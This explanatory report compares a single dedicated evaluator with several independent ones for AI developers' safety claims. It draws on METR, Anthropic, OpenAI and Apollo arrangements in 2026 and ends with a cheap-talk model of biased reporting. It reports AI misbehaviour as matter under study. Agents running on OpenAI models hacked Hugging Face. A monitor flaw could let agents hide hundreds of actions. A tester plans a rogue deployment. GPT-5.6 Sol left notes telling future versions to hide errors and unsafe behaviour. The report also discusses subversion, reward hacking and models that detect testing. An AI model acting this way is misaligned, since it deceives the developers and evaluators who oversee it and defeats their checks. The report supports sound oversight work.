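# One Dedicated Evaluator or Several Independent Ones for an AI Developer's Safety Claims

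## What do outside evaluators do, and to whom do they report?

Companies that build the most capable AI systems, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, publish statements about how dangerous those systems are. A safety claim is a developer's statement that a system lacks a dangerous capability or tendency, or that a safeguard works. Outsiders can rarely check such a claim on their own, because the company holds most of the evidence. An evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests the system or checks the claim. The reader is whoever relies on the evaluator's report, whether that is the public, a regulator, a customer or the developer's own board.

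A developer could give deep access to one dedicated evaluator, which would continuously follow all the developer's safety claims. Or several evaluators could work independently, each probably with less access. Which arrangement informs the reader better depends on what happens to a claim as it passes from the developer to the reader.

### One claim, followed to the reader

In February 2026 Anthropic wrote a report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, meaning that it might act on its own in ways that help bring about a later catastrophe. Anthropic's "alignment assessment" of the model, which combined simulated scenarios, monitoring of early use and inspection of the model's internals, had found no evidence of dangerous goals. That result is reassuring only if the model could not have hidden such goals, so Anthropic also claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to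 be able to hide misaligned goals from an assessment like this one.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report. According to the appendix of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic sent METR a draft with proposed redactions on 11 February. METR asked for clarification on more than two dozen points and sent back a draft review on 25 February. Anthropic then revised its report, and METR dropped two significant and six minor objections in an updated version of the review. METR sent both versions to Anthropic for clearance on 4 March. Anthropic had a general right to veto publication but did not use it, though METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about the model's training. On 12 March METR (2026) published both versions and advised readers to use the earlier one.

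METR graded the claim about hiding goals "Uncertain". It agreed that the assessment had found nothing, but it had doubts about the tests. A model may notice that it is being tested and behave accordingly, and Anthropic had limited evidence on how well Opus 4.6 could disguise its reasoning if trained to. METR still agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion, that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. Readers had to go on to the tables to learn that METR could not vouch for one of the four general claims behind that conclusion.

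Some of the information that influenced METR was never made public. Anthropic cut five passages from the public version of its report, and private correspondence led METR to soften or withdraw several objections. METR judged that the redacted passages had little influence on its conclusions, but readers cannot verify that judgment. Buck, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research writing on the forum LessWrong, calls the practice "evidence-laundering", meaning that the evaluator's conclusion depends on facts that its report leaves out. He does not mean the term as a criticism and expects to replace it. Drawing conclusions from evidence that cannot be published is much of the reason for having evaluators. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic says that it cannot publish everything about its safety work, so it gives evaluators deep access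 and expects evidence and reasoned conclusions in return.

### New tests, reviews of evidence and checks on procedure

An evaluator can run new tests on the system, review the evidence the developer already has, or check how the developer produced that evidence. People tend to call all three "evaluation", though they reveal different faults.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report also argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development, based mainly on a survey of 16 of Anthropic's own staff. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found a flaw in the survey's answer scale. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", which covered every probability below 50%, so 16 such answers would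 fit a probability of 1% as well as one of 40%.

Anthropic followed up only with the five respondents who first gave less reassuring answers, so any pressure in the follow-up could only make the answers more reassuring. METR saw only summaries of the exchanges and had no reason to think the pressure was strong. It did learn that one of the five had never directly answered the question, although Anthropic had written that no participant thought the model met the threshold. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on its own test results and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. It considered Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish the conclusion.

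*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, divides the work a little differently. "Confirmation" covers rerunning the developer's tests, reviewing its methods and reviewing its whole argument. "Robustness" covers tests that outsiders design themselves, including attempts to break safeguards. "Supplementation" covers specialists who fill gaps in the developer's own staff, which helps the developer more directly than it helps the reader. The forum acknowledges that each kind of confirmation has limits. Rerunning a test exposes errors in scoring but not flaws in the test's design. A review of methods cannot catch mistakes that appear only when somebody runs the test. A review of the argument relies on documents that describe the safeguards as the developer intended them.

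New tests are not always feasible either. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI trained the model to be as dangerous as it could, to estimate the worst case. Few organisations outside the large laboratories could repeat that work, so OpenAI asked outsiders to criticise its methods and results, and changed the final training process in response, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Buck expects that outsiders in general will produce only a small share of the facts that matter and will otherwise analyse facts that the company reports. If he is right, the reader depends mainly on what the company chose to measure and hand over.

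None of this work certifies that a model is safe. UK AISI, the British government's institute for testing AI models, warned in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, that the science was too young for that. METR said in an earlier post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything.

### Where the developer's incentives enter

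A developer can shape what the reader learns without interfering with the evaluator's reasoning. For one thing, it usually chooses the evaluator. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (October 2026) cites experts who worry about the reviews' independence because Anthropic and OpenAI decide who carries them out.

The most familiar worry about outside evaluators is that pay could influence their findings. OpenAI offers compensation to all its outside assessors, though some decline it, and says that payment never depends on the results. That rules out paying for a favorable result, but an assessor may still hope for another contract. METR takes no compensation for its evaluations, but according to its *Featured Research* page, developers have given it access and free tokens to use their models. An evaluator that takes no fee can still lose this access.

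Access can matter more than money. In July 2026 agents running on OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and METR and Redwood Research went to OpenAI to investigate. Reuters reports that a planned two-day visit became six days over three visits, and that the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. With less persistence or less time, they would have based their conclusions on the less complete transcripts. The two organisations praised the access they got. They also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting, an influence that didn't require any request from OpenAI.

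A redaction right lets the developer remove parts of a report before publication, and a veto lets it block the whole report. Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 require its written approval before an assessor publishes. By October 2026, the companies and evaluators were renegotiating such terms. Redactions do less harm when the evaluator can tell readers how much they matter. For example, METR stated at the top of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers four developers, that nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where the text noted otherwise.

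The timing of evaluations gets less attention than it should. UK AISI said its quickest automated testing takes one to two weeks, including reporting, and its most thorough testing takes several weeks. A developer that hands over a model ten days before launch therefore leaves no time for the most thorough testing before release. A report that comes weeks after release can't inform the decision to release, but it can draw on how the model behaves in use. METR said it would have been less confident about Opus 4.6 had the model not already been public for weeks without a major incident.

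### How many evaluators, and independent of whom?

People who call for "more independent evaluation" may want more evaluators, evaluators who are less controlled by the developer, or evaluators who work more separately from each other. The last two are different kinds of independence, and an arrangement can have much of one and little of the other. An evaluator is independent of the developer to the extent that the developer doesn't control its appointment, pay, access, methods or publication. To be independent of each other, evaluators must not coordinate or see one another's reports before finishing their own, and their errors must have different causes.

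The Hugging Face investigation involved two organisations outside OpenAI, which wrote one report together from material OpenAI supplied. If the gaps in the transcripts had gone unnoticed, both would have missed the same things, so two evaluators were no better than one for that kind of error. Conversely, two firms paid by the developer might use such different methods that their mistakes have nothing in common. The Frontier Model Forum says that agreement strengthens confidence if independent parties reach it by different methods. Anthropic uses AI models to scan its training environments for incentives to seek power, and METR similarly recommended using several different models for such reviews, in case one missed something important.

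The number of evaluators also doesn't show how they divide the work. A developer could truthfully advertise "four evaluators" whether all four test the same claims (replication) or each tests a different one (division of scope). Suppose, with figures invented for illustration, that a developer makes four safety claims, one of which is false, and that any evaluator who examines a false claim has a 20% chance of missing the problem. If each evaluator takes one claim, the false one has a 20% chance of going undetected. A single evaluator who examined all four would do as well, if equally skilled at each. If instead all four evaluators examine every claim, and their errors are unrelated, the chance falls to 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0016, or 1 in 625, but this takes sixteen examinations instead of four.

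Some evaluators already divide the work by subject. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. METR did not review the corresponding sections of the February report. There are good reasons to have specialists review their own subjects, but some claims do not fit within one specialty. For example, Anthropic treated automation of AI research as an early warning for automation of other dangerous research. METR thought this was probably correct but did not examine it deeply because it lacked expertise in fields such as biology and cybersecurity.

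### How good is the reader's information?

Two measures help in comparing such arrangements. The first is the average size of the reader's error about the level of risk, E|*r̂* − *r*|, where *r* is the true level and *r̂* is the reader's estimate after the report. The second is the chance that no warning reaches the reader when a serious hazard exists, which depends on both detection and publication. If an evaluator finds 80% of serious hazards and 75% of those findings are published, the reader is warned about 60% of the hazards and not about the other 40%.

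An arrangement can do well on average error and badly on missed hazards. Suppose two of 100 systems carry a serious hazard. An evaluator who clears all 100 leaves a trusting reader wrong about two systems and reports neither hazard. An evaluator who flags both dangerous systems and ten harmless ones leaves the same reader wrong about ten systems but reports both hazards. Most people who worry about catastrophe would prefer the second evaluator, despite the larger average error.

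A reader can also be less trusting, and treat each of those twelve warnings as a one-in-six chance of real danger. This applies Bayes' rule. The reader estimates how likely the report would be if the hazard existed and how likely if it did not, then multiplies the prior odds of the hazard by the ratio of the first likelihood to the second. The source's bias affects that ratio. Bias here means the gap between what an evaluator wants the reader to believe or do and what the evidence warrants. The table again uses invented figures, for a reader who starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that a model can evade its developer's monitoring.

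| Evaluator | Warns if the model can evade monitoring | Warns if it cannot | Reader's probability after an all-clear | Reader's probability after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 80% | 5% | 2% | 64% |
| Leans towards the developer | 40% | 1% | 6% | 82% |
| Clears every model | 0% | 0% | 10% | no warning ever comes |

An all-clear from an evaluator friendly to the developer deserves less weight than one from a neutral evaluator, and a warning deserves more. To adjust for this, readers need to know roughly how the evaluator leans. An evaluator that expects the adjustment may write its report differently, and formal models of biased reporting start from that possibility.

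A missing report can also be evidence, if readers know that one was due. While Anthropic held its veto over the Opus 4.6 review, it let METR say publicly that the review was under way, so outsiders could have noticed if the report was suppressed. Deciding how much to infer from missing information is harder. Buck describes a dilemma for evaluators who rate companies. If they make a best guess about whatever a developer withholds, the worst performers have a reason to withhold it, but if they assume the worst, nobody can take their ratings at face value. AI Lab Watch, a project that scores developers, at first marked Google down on security because Google disclosed little, and some people at Google DeepMind found the ratings less credible as a result.

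The "Uncertain" on hidden goals matters because of the same arithmetic. A clean alignment assessment makes hidden goals less probable only to the extent that a model with hidden goals would have failed it. If such a model would have passed just as easily as one without them, the ratio is one, and the assessment should not change the reader's belief. METR did not conclude that this was true of its assessment of Opus 4.6, but it could not rule it out.

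## How do AI developers use outside evaluators today?

In 2026, AI developers worked with outside evaluators in three main ways. METR studied four developers together and published a single report on them. Anthropic gave METR nearly the same access as an employee and offered other evaluators less. OpenAI signed separate agreements with four organisations, each covering a different subject. METR was also one of those four organisations, so readers following all three arrangements often get the same organisation's judgment.

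### One evaluator, four developers

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, covers OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. According to the podcast host Robert Wiblin, METR asked what newly trained models could get away with inside the companies that built them, before anyone outside knew the models existed. For one part of the study, a tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic. His task was to imagine being an evil version of Anthropic's model Claude and work out how to start a "rogue deployment" (roughly, a copy of the model running outside the company's control) without getting caught.

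METR wrote private reports as well as the public one, and it needed approval to disclose non-public information. Readers of the public report therefore have to rely on METR's account of how much the omissions matter.

This design is good for comparing companies. The same people put similar questions to all four, so differences in the results are less likely to come from differences in method. However, a blind spot in METR's method would affect its findings on all four, and comparing the companies would not reveal it. The study also covered only February and March, months before the attack on Hugging Face.

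### The September pledges

After the attack, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators more continuous access. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in a September essay that AI companies have outside evaluators work inside them, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would follow Anthropic in expanding evaluators' access, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes him as promising "employee-like access" to internal systems, and critics have since judged OpenAI against that phrase.

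Outside evaluators used to test a model only when it was nearly finished, shortly before release. Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, argues for embedding evaluators in AI companies because testing at that stage is too late (*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, 29 September 2026). The behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it. A misaligned model might also do its worst damage while only the company's own staff are using it, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. And many risks depend on the company as much as on the model, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs, which an evaluator who receives only a finished model cannot check.

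OpenAI had already tried a small version of embedded evaluation. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They were accompanied on site and used devices lent by OpenAI that never left the premises. They found several new vulnerabilities, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The evaluators could not independently disclose what it had redacted. OpenAI said it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the patches.

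Ten days after Altman's pledge, OpenAI published four areas for assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that one principle was allowing time to fix problems before the findings are published. A delay makes sense for a flaw like the one in the monitoring system, because agents could exploit it until OpenAI fixed it. A delay is harder to justify when assessors find that OpenAI's evidence doesn't support its claim, because publishing that finding wouldn't help anyone carry out an attack.

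### The October dispute over publication

By mid-October, the hardest question in the negotiations was who would control the reports. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The companies also worried that evaluators' staff might take what they learned to rivals.

These fears may be genuine. A person familiar with the discussions told Reuters that the information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can be the same information an evaluator needs to assess a risk. Model architecture is a plausible example. The way a model carries out its reasoning affects whether anyone can monitor that reasoning, and a competitor might copy the design.

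On 14 October METR proposed its own terms. Developers would allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and evaluators would disclose limits on their access and any redactions. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR the next day. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open in negotiations.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Six METR employees now have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. The METR employees still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture.

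Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories, and according to Infobae, METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing the redacted information. Earlier in the year, by contrast, Anthropic held a general veto over the Opus 4.6 review.

METR is so far the only evaluator on the top tier. Evaluators on the middle tier receive less information but have similar rights to publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. Those on the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is on this tier for its review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons. It had already published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving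 SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the current review.

Anthropic also said that an evaluator of frontier models must have expertise, economic and operational independence from the developer, sufficient access, and freedom to publish its observations without prior restrictions. SecureBio's present terms don't meet the last condition. A favourable review of the biological chapter from SecureBio should therefore reassure a reader less than an equally favourable one from METR, even if SecureBio knows far more about biology, because Anthropic could have stopped SecureBio from publishing an unfavourable one.

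Anthropic is working on an arrangement with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, whose commercial interests also raise questions. It is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Anthropic compares the scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison fits the evaluators' daily work better than the way they are appointed, since Anthropic chose METR, while banks do not choose their examiners.

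METR's role at Anthropic is the closest any 2026 arrangement comes to a dedicated evaluator. METR has broad scope and deep access, and it is allowed to publish unfavorable findings. Outsiders can't yet judge how the terms work when the two disagree, for instance if METR wants to describe a serious incident and Anthropic thinks the description would reveal how it trains its models. METR has said that its report will describe the scope, access and other limitations of its work.

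### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator inside a company also depends on employees who are willing to talk. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. At least two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during that investigation. According to his account, quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), OpenAI told him orally, without giving details, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes the real reason was his repeated warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as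 an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies doing. Wang wrote that anyone still at OpenAI who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be fired next.

OpenAI rejects this account. In a statement of 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders wrote that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and a significant breach of trust beyond what the three researchers described in their open letter. They said OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns, and that many of its researchers already work productively with outside safety organisations. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which people familiar with the matter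 said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation, though OpenAI said the misconduct went further than that.

Both versions involve contact with outside evaluators, but they differ on whether the researchers broke the rules. OpenAI has said that it keeps individual employment matters private and that a public exchange would not be productive, and outsiders can't settle the question without its evidence. The damage to evaluation depends only partly on the answer. An employee who can't tell what Korbak did wrong doesn't know how to avoid it, so the safest course is to say less to METR. In their letter, the three researchers warned of such an effect on their former colleagues.

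They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to pull back from METR. OpenAI replied that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, and in November it signed with METR and other organisations.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI says it gives each of them some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what the assessment needs. These can include source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (versions of a model saved partway through training). The agreements with the four organizations differ a good deal.

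**Apollo Research** is sending six people for four months. They will look for "subversion", meaning attempts by a model to undermine the mechanisms that keep it, or its successors, aligned and under control. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* mentions a case that OpenAI itself had published. During training, its model GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for future versions of itself, advising them to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from the user. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the claims that Apollo will assess:

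- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert.
- Strong evaluations and attempts to provoke subversion do not produce it.
- Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI used them internally.
- Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

These claims are unusually precise, and they depend on one another. If subversive reasoning were undetectable, finding no attempts in internal records would be weak evidence that none had occurred. But a single clear attempt would refute the claim about internal use.

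Apollo will receive relevant code, datasets and training results, including the models' recorded reasoning and the rewards they earned, and it can query checkpoints. OpenAI limits this access to agreed claims, models and periods. It may withhold information for reasons of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable. The same rule covers redactions, which can include the evidence behind Apollo's conclusions. Apollo plans two public reports, one on training incentives and one on the remaining claims. It may explain in these reports how redactions affected its conclusions.

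Under a separate rule, Apollo can't publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule keeps rumours out of the report, but it also means Apollo needs OpenAI's consent to publish a true remark that no document supports.

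METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned high scores.) METR can sample checkpoints and read records of what the model did in training and testing. OpenAI chose the run, but METR sets its own priorities within it, so it can look for problems nobody had listed. OpenAI and METR have also preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the alignment work would be less expansive than METR had proposed in October. METR had written that independent experimenters would ideally have about as much access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

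**Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing the tests that OpenAI runs after training to detect deception, manipulation and "reward hacking", in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is the most useful public description of any of the four agreements because it lists each term. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and supplies devices and office space. OpenAI must approve each team member and can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The team can see a large number of transcripts and the unedited reasoning of a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally. The team can ask OpenAI for more, and Transluce will report what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

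Transluce keeps editorial control of its report, but OpenAI may request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings, and Transluce can take disputes directly to the committee.

**Goodfire**, whose researchers study the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs. The primary audience is OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. In the Frontier Model Forum's terms, it is supplementation. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but only the other three firms are checking specific claims on behalf of outsiders.

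The table sets these terms beside the other arrangements of 2026.

| Evaluator and developer | Subject | Team, time and pay | Access | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at four developers | What new models could get away with inside each company | Covers February and March 2026; METR takes no fee | Included three weeks inside Anthropic for one tester | Private reports and a public one, after approval of disclosures |
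| METR at Anthropic (top tier) | Risks, incidents and practices | Six staff; no fee | Close to that of a risk assessment employee; no customer data, privileged material or architecture | No veto; narrow redactions that METR may criticise |
| SecureBio at Anthropic (lowest tier) | Chemical and biological weapons chapter | One chapter of the August risk report | Narrow | Anthropic must approve publication |
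| METR and Redwood at OpenAI (summer pilot) | Monitoring of internal agents | One researcher each, three weeks | Code, documentation and some staff, accompanied on site | Full report to OpenAI; public summary with redactions that the evaluators couldn't disclose |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Four claims about subversion | Six staff, four months | Agreed claims, models and periods; employees chosen by OpenAI | Two public reports; redactions, whose effect Apollo may explain |
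| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run; later, monitoring | No fee | Checkpoints and records from that run | Under OpenAI's protocols on publication and disclosure periods |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Staff approved by OpenAI, six weeks; no fee | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts | Public report on released models only; full findings to a board committee |
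| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training | Interpretability researchers working inside OpenAI | Model internals | Mainly to OpenAI's researchers; some publication |

### Does more than one evaluator test the same claim?

OpenAI has not assigned any claim to two evaluators. Their subjects do touch, however, and it matters how.

METR and Apollo will both study what happens in training. METR will search one run for misaligned behaviour, and Apollo will ask whether training rewards subversion. If METR found that the model in that run had repeatedly tried to switch off a monitor and had scored well when it succeeded, that would be strong evidence against OpenAI's claim about training incentives, whatever Apollo concluded. But OpenAI agrees on the models with each evaluator separately, so the two may not be studying the same model.

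Apollo's work also overlaps with Transluce's. A clean result on OpenAI's alignment tests can support the claim that strong evaluations do not produce subversion, but only if the tests are good, and Transluce is reviewing their quality. If Transluce found them weak, Apollo would have to rely on its own tests. Apollo's work similarly overlaps with METR's on monitoring. Apollo asks whether anyone could detect subversive reasoning, while METR's second assessment would show whether OpenAI's monitors do catch misbehaviour. The monitors could miss reasoning that Apollo correctly judged detectable.

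In all these cases, one evaluator's argument relies on another's result. This can help expose errors, because two reports might contradict each other, but it gives a reader much less protection than replication would. If Apollo overlooks an incentive to subvert in a model that METR never examines, nobody else has the job of finding it. And as in the Hugging Face investigation, a gap in OpenAI's records could mislead all the evaluators.

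Anthropic's outside evaluators may come to repeat more of each other's work. Faculty's planned work covers model evaluations, adversarial testing and whether models behave as intended, and the last of these is also in METR's field. It is not settled whether the two will check the same claims about the same models.

### Is this employee-like access?

Judged by Altman's wording, the critics are right. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, even though it had good reason to be polite about a partner. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of them seem able to talk to employees. She also said that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team,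 the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It says assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list and have a way to obtain statements from the company about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the access covers the tools and models most important for assessing key safety claims.

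A list of approved employees has some merit, particularly after the October dismissals, because those on it know that OpenAI permits them to talk to evaluators. But other employees lack that assurance. Von Arx says that employees help evaluators find their blind spots, and an evaluator can't request an interview about a problem it has never heard of. With access to internal discussions, the Hugging Face investigators might have learned sooner about the gaps in their transcripts.

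Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the investigation covers and can set different terms for each assessor, which a truly independent investigation would not allow. The first objection also applies, less strongly, to Anthropic, which chose its evaluators and decided what to put off limits. The second is less convincing because a team that reviews tests and a team that searches a training run need different things, and identical terms would probably give one of them too little.

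More access would not help much without enough people to use it. The three researchers on the Hugging Face investigation had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment and reliability they described as significantly worse than human researchers'. They had six days on site, or at most 18 person-days, while Apollo's six people will have about 24 person-months if they all work full time. For a claim that depends on reading a great many transcripts, the extra time may be more useful than a Slack account.

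The ban on publishing Transluce's results about internal-only models seems harder to defend. Apollo's argument for embedding evaluators was that some of the worst risks arise before release, when outsiders can't see the model. Under Transluce's terms, the public won't learn what the team found in such a model, though a board committee will. The public is still better off than it was with the summer pilot, because Transluce can say whether OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

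Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements, since nobody forced OpenAI to make them, but concludes that they fall short of Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI linked them to its commitments under the White House accord, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September, and did not mention the pledge. He worries that OpenAI is retreating from the pledge but hopes that the pilots are a step towards it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also presents its agreement as a pilot, although Apollo had said in September that meaningful testing requires employee-equivalent access.

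Transluce's team is due to start in early December 2026. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment, with broader access, in early 2027, but they have not finalised the details. Transluce's list of which requests OpenAI granted and which it refused should be the first public evidence of how OpenAI uses its discretion.

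## What can one evaluator convey if the developer controls its report?

An evaluator's report usually contains evidence, such as test scores and transcripts, and conclusions, such as "the risk is very low". Readers can check published evidence to some extent, but they have to take a conclusion on trust if the evidence for it is missing. Economists model the first situation as verifiable disclosure, in which people can withhold evidence but cannot fake it, and the second as cheap talk, in which people can freely make statements that the reader cannot check. A developer that cuts the evidence from a report and leaves the conclusion turns verifiable disclosure into cheap talk.

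Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgment. The science of how humans might lose control of AI is young, and companies rarely make claims precise enough for an outsider to verify or refute. A financial auditor can sign a short opinion because readers know which accounting rules the company had to follow. AI has no comparable rules yet, so it is hard to know what an evaluator's verdict means without seeing the evidence behind it.

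### What a biased evaluator can credibly say

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, asked how much an informed person can tell a decision-maker whose interests differ somewhat from their own. With an evaluator as the informed person, the model runs like this:

1. The evaluator learns how safe a system is. This "state", *s*, is a number between 0 (very dangerous) and 1 (very safe). Beforehand, the reader considers every value equally likely.
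2. The evaluator sends the reader a message. It can say anything, and lying carries no penalty.
3. The reader estimates the system's safety and wants the estimate to be as close as possible to *s*.
4. The evaluator wants the estimate to be as close as possible to *s* + *b*, where *b* is its bias. Both sides measure their loss by the square of the distance.

Suppose the reader knows that *b* is 0.1, meaning that the evaluator wants the reader to think every system is 0.1 safer than it is. The evaluator might want this because it hopes the developer will invite it back.

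If the developer controls the report, the evaluator cannot credibly report an exact safety level. If the reader believed any number the evaluator gave, an evaluator that had found a safety level of 0.5 would report 0.6. A reader who expected this would subtract 0.1, so the evaluator would report 0.7, and so on until the report reached the top of the scale. The evaluator would want to offset any discount the reader applied.

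Coarse reports can survive. Let the evaluator say only whether safety is below or above some boundary *x*. A reader who believes "below *x*" estimates the middle of that range, *x*/2, and a reader who believes "above *x*" estimates (1 + *x*)/2. For the evaluator to have no reason to lie on either side, it must be indifferent when safety is exactly *x*. Its preferred estimate, *x* + *b*, must therefore lie halfway between the two estimates it can produce:

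*x* + *b* = ½ [*x*/2 + (1 + *x*)/2], which gives *x* = ½ − 2*b*.

With *b* = 0.1, the boundary is 0.3. The reader estimates 0.15 after "below 0.3" and 0.65 after "above 0.3". An evaluator that finds a safety level of 0.25 wants the reader to believe 0.35, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it truthfully reports "below 0.3". If it finds 0.35, it wants the reader to believe 0.45, which is closer to 0.65, so it truthfully reports "above 0.3".

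A third message is impossible with this much bias. The same condition applies at every boundary, so each range must be 4*b*, or 0.4, longer than the range below it. Even if the lowest range had almost no length, three ranges would need a total length of 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, and the scale is only 1 long.

A two-word vocabulary still reduces the reader's error. The mean squared error within a range of length *L* is *L*²/12, so the overall error is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031, compared with 1/12, or about 0.083, with no report. The average size of the error, the measure used at the start of this report, falls from 0.25 to 0.145. If the bias falls to 0.05, the evaluator can use three messages and the mean squared error drops to 0.016. If the bias is 0.2, the boundary between the two messages moves down to 0.1 and the error rises to 0.061. At a bias of 0.25 or more, the evaluator can convey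 nothing. These are upper limits on what the evaluator can convey, because a reader may ignore the report, and an evaluator that expects this has no reason to choose its words carefully.

In the example, the reassuring message is much vaguer than the warning. "Above 0.3" covers seven-tenths of the scale, from fairly dangerous systems to nearly perfect ones, while "below 0.3" covers three-tenths. Because the evaluator prefers to reassure, it does so even for some rather unsafe systems, and the reader can't tell these from the best ones. It warns only when a system is unsafe enough to outweigh that preference, so its warning is more precise. If the evaluator were equally biased towards alarm, the boundary would be at 0.7 and its warnings would be vaguer than its reassurances.

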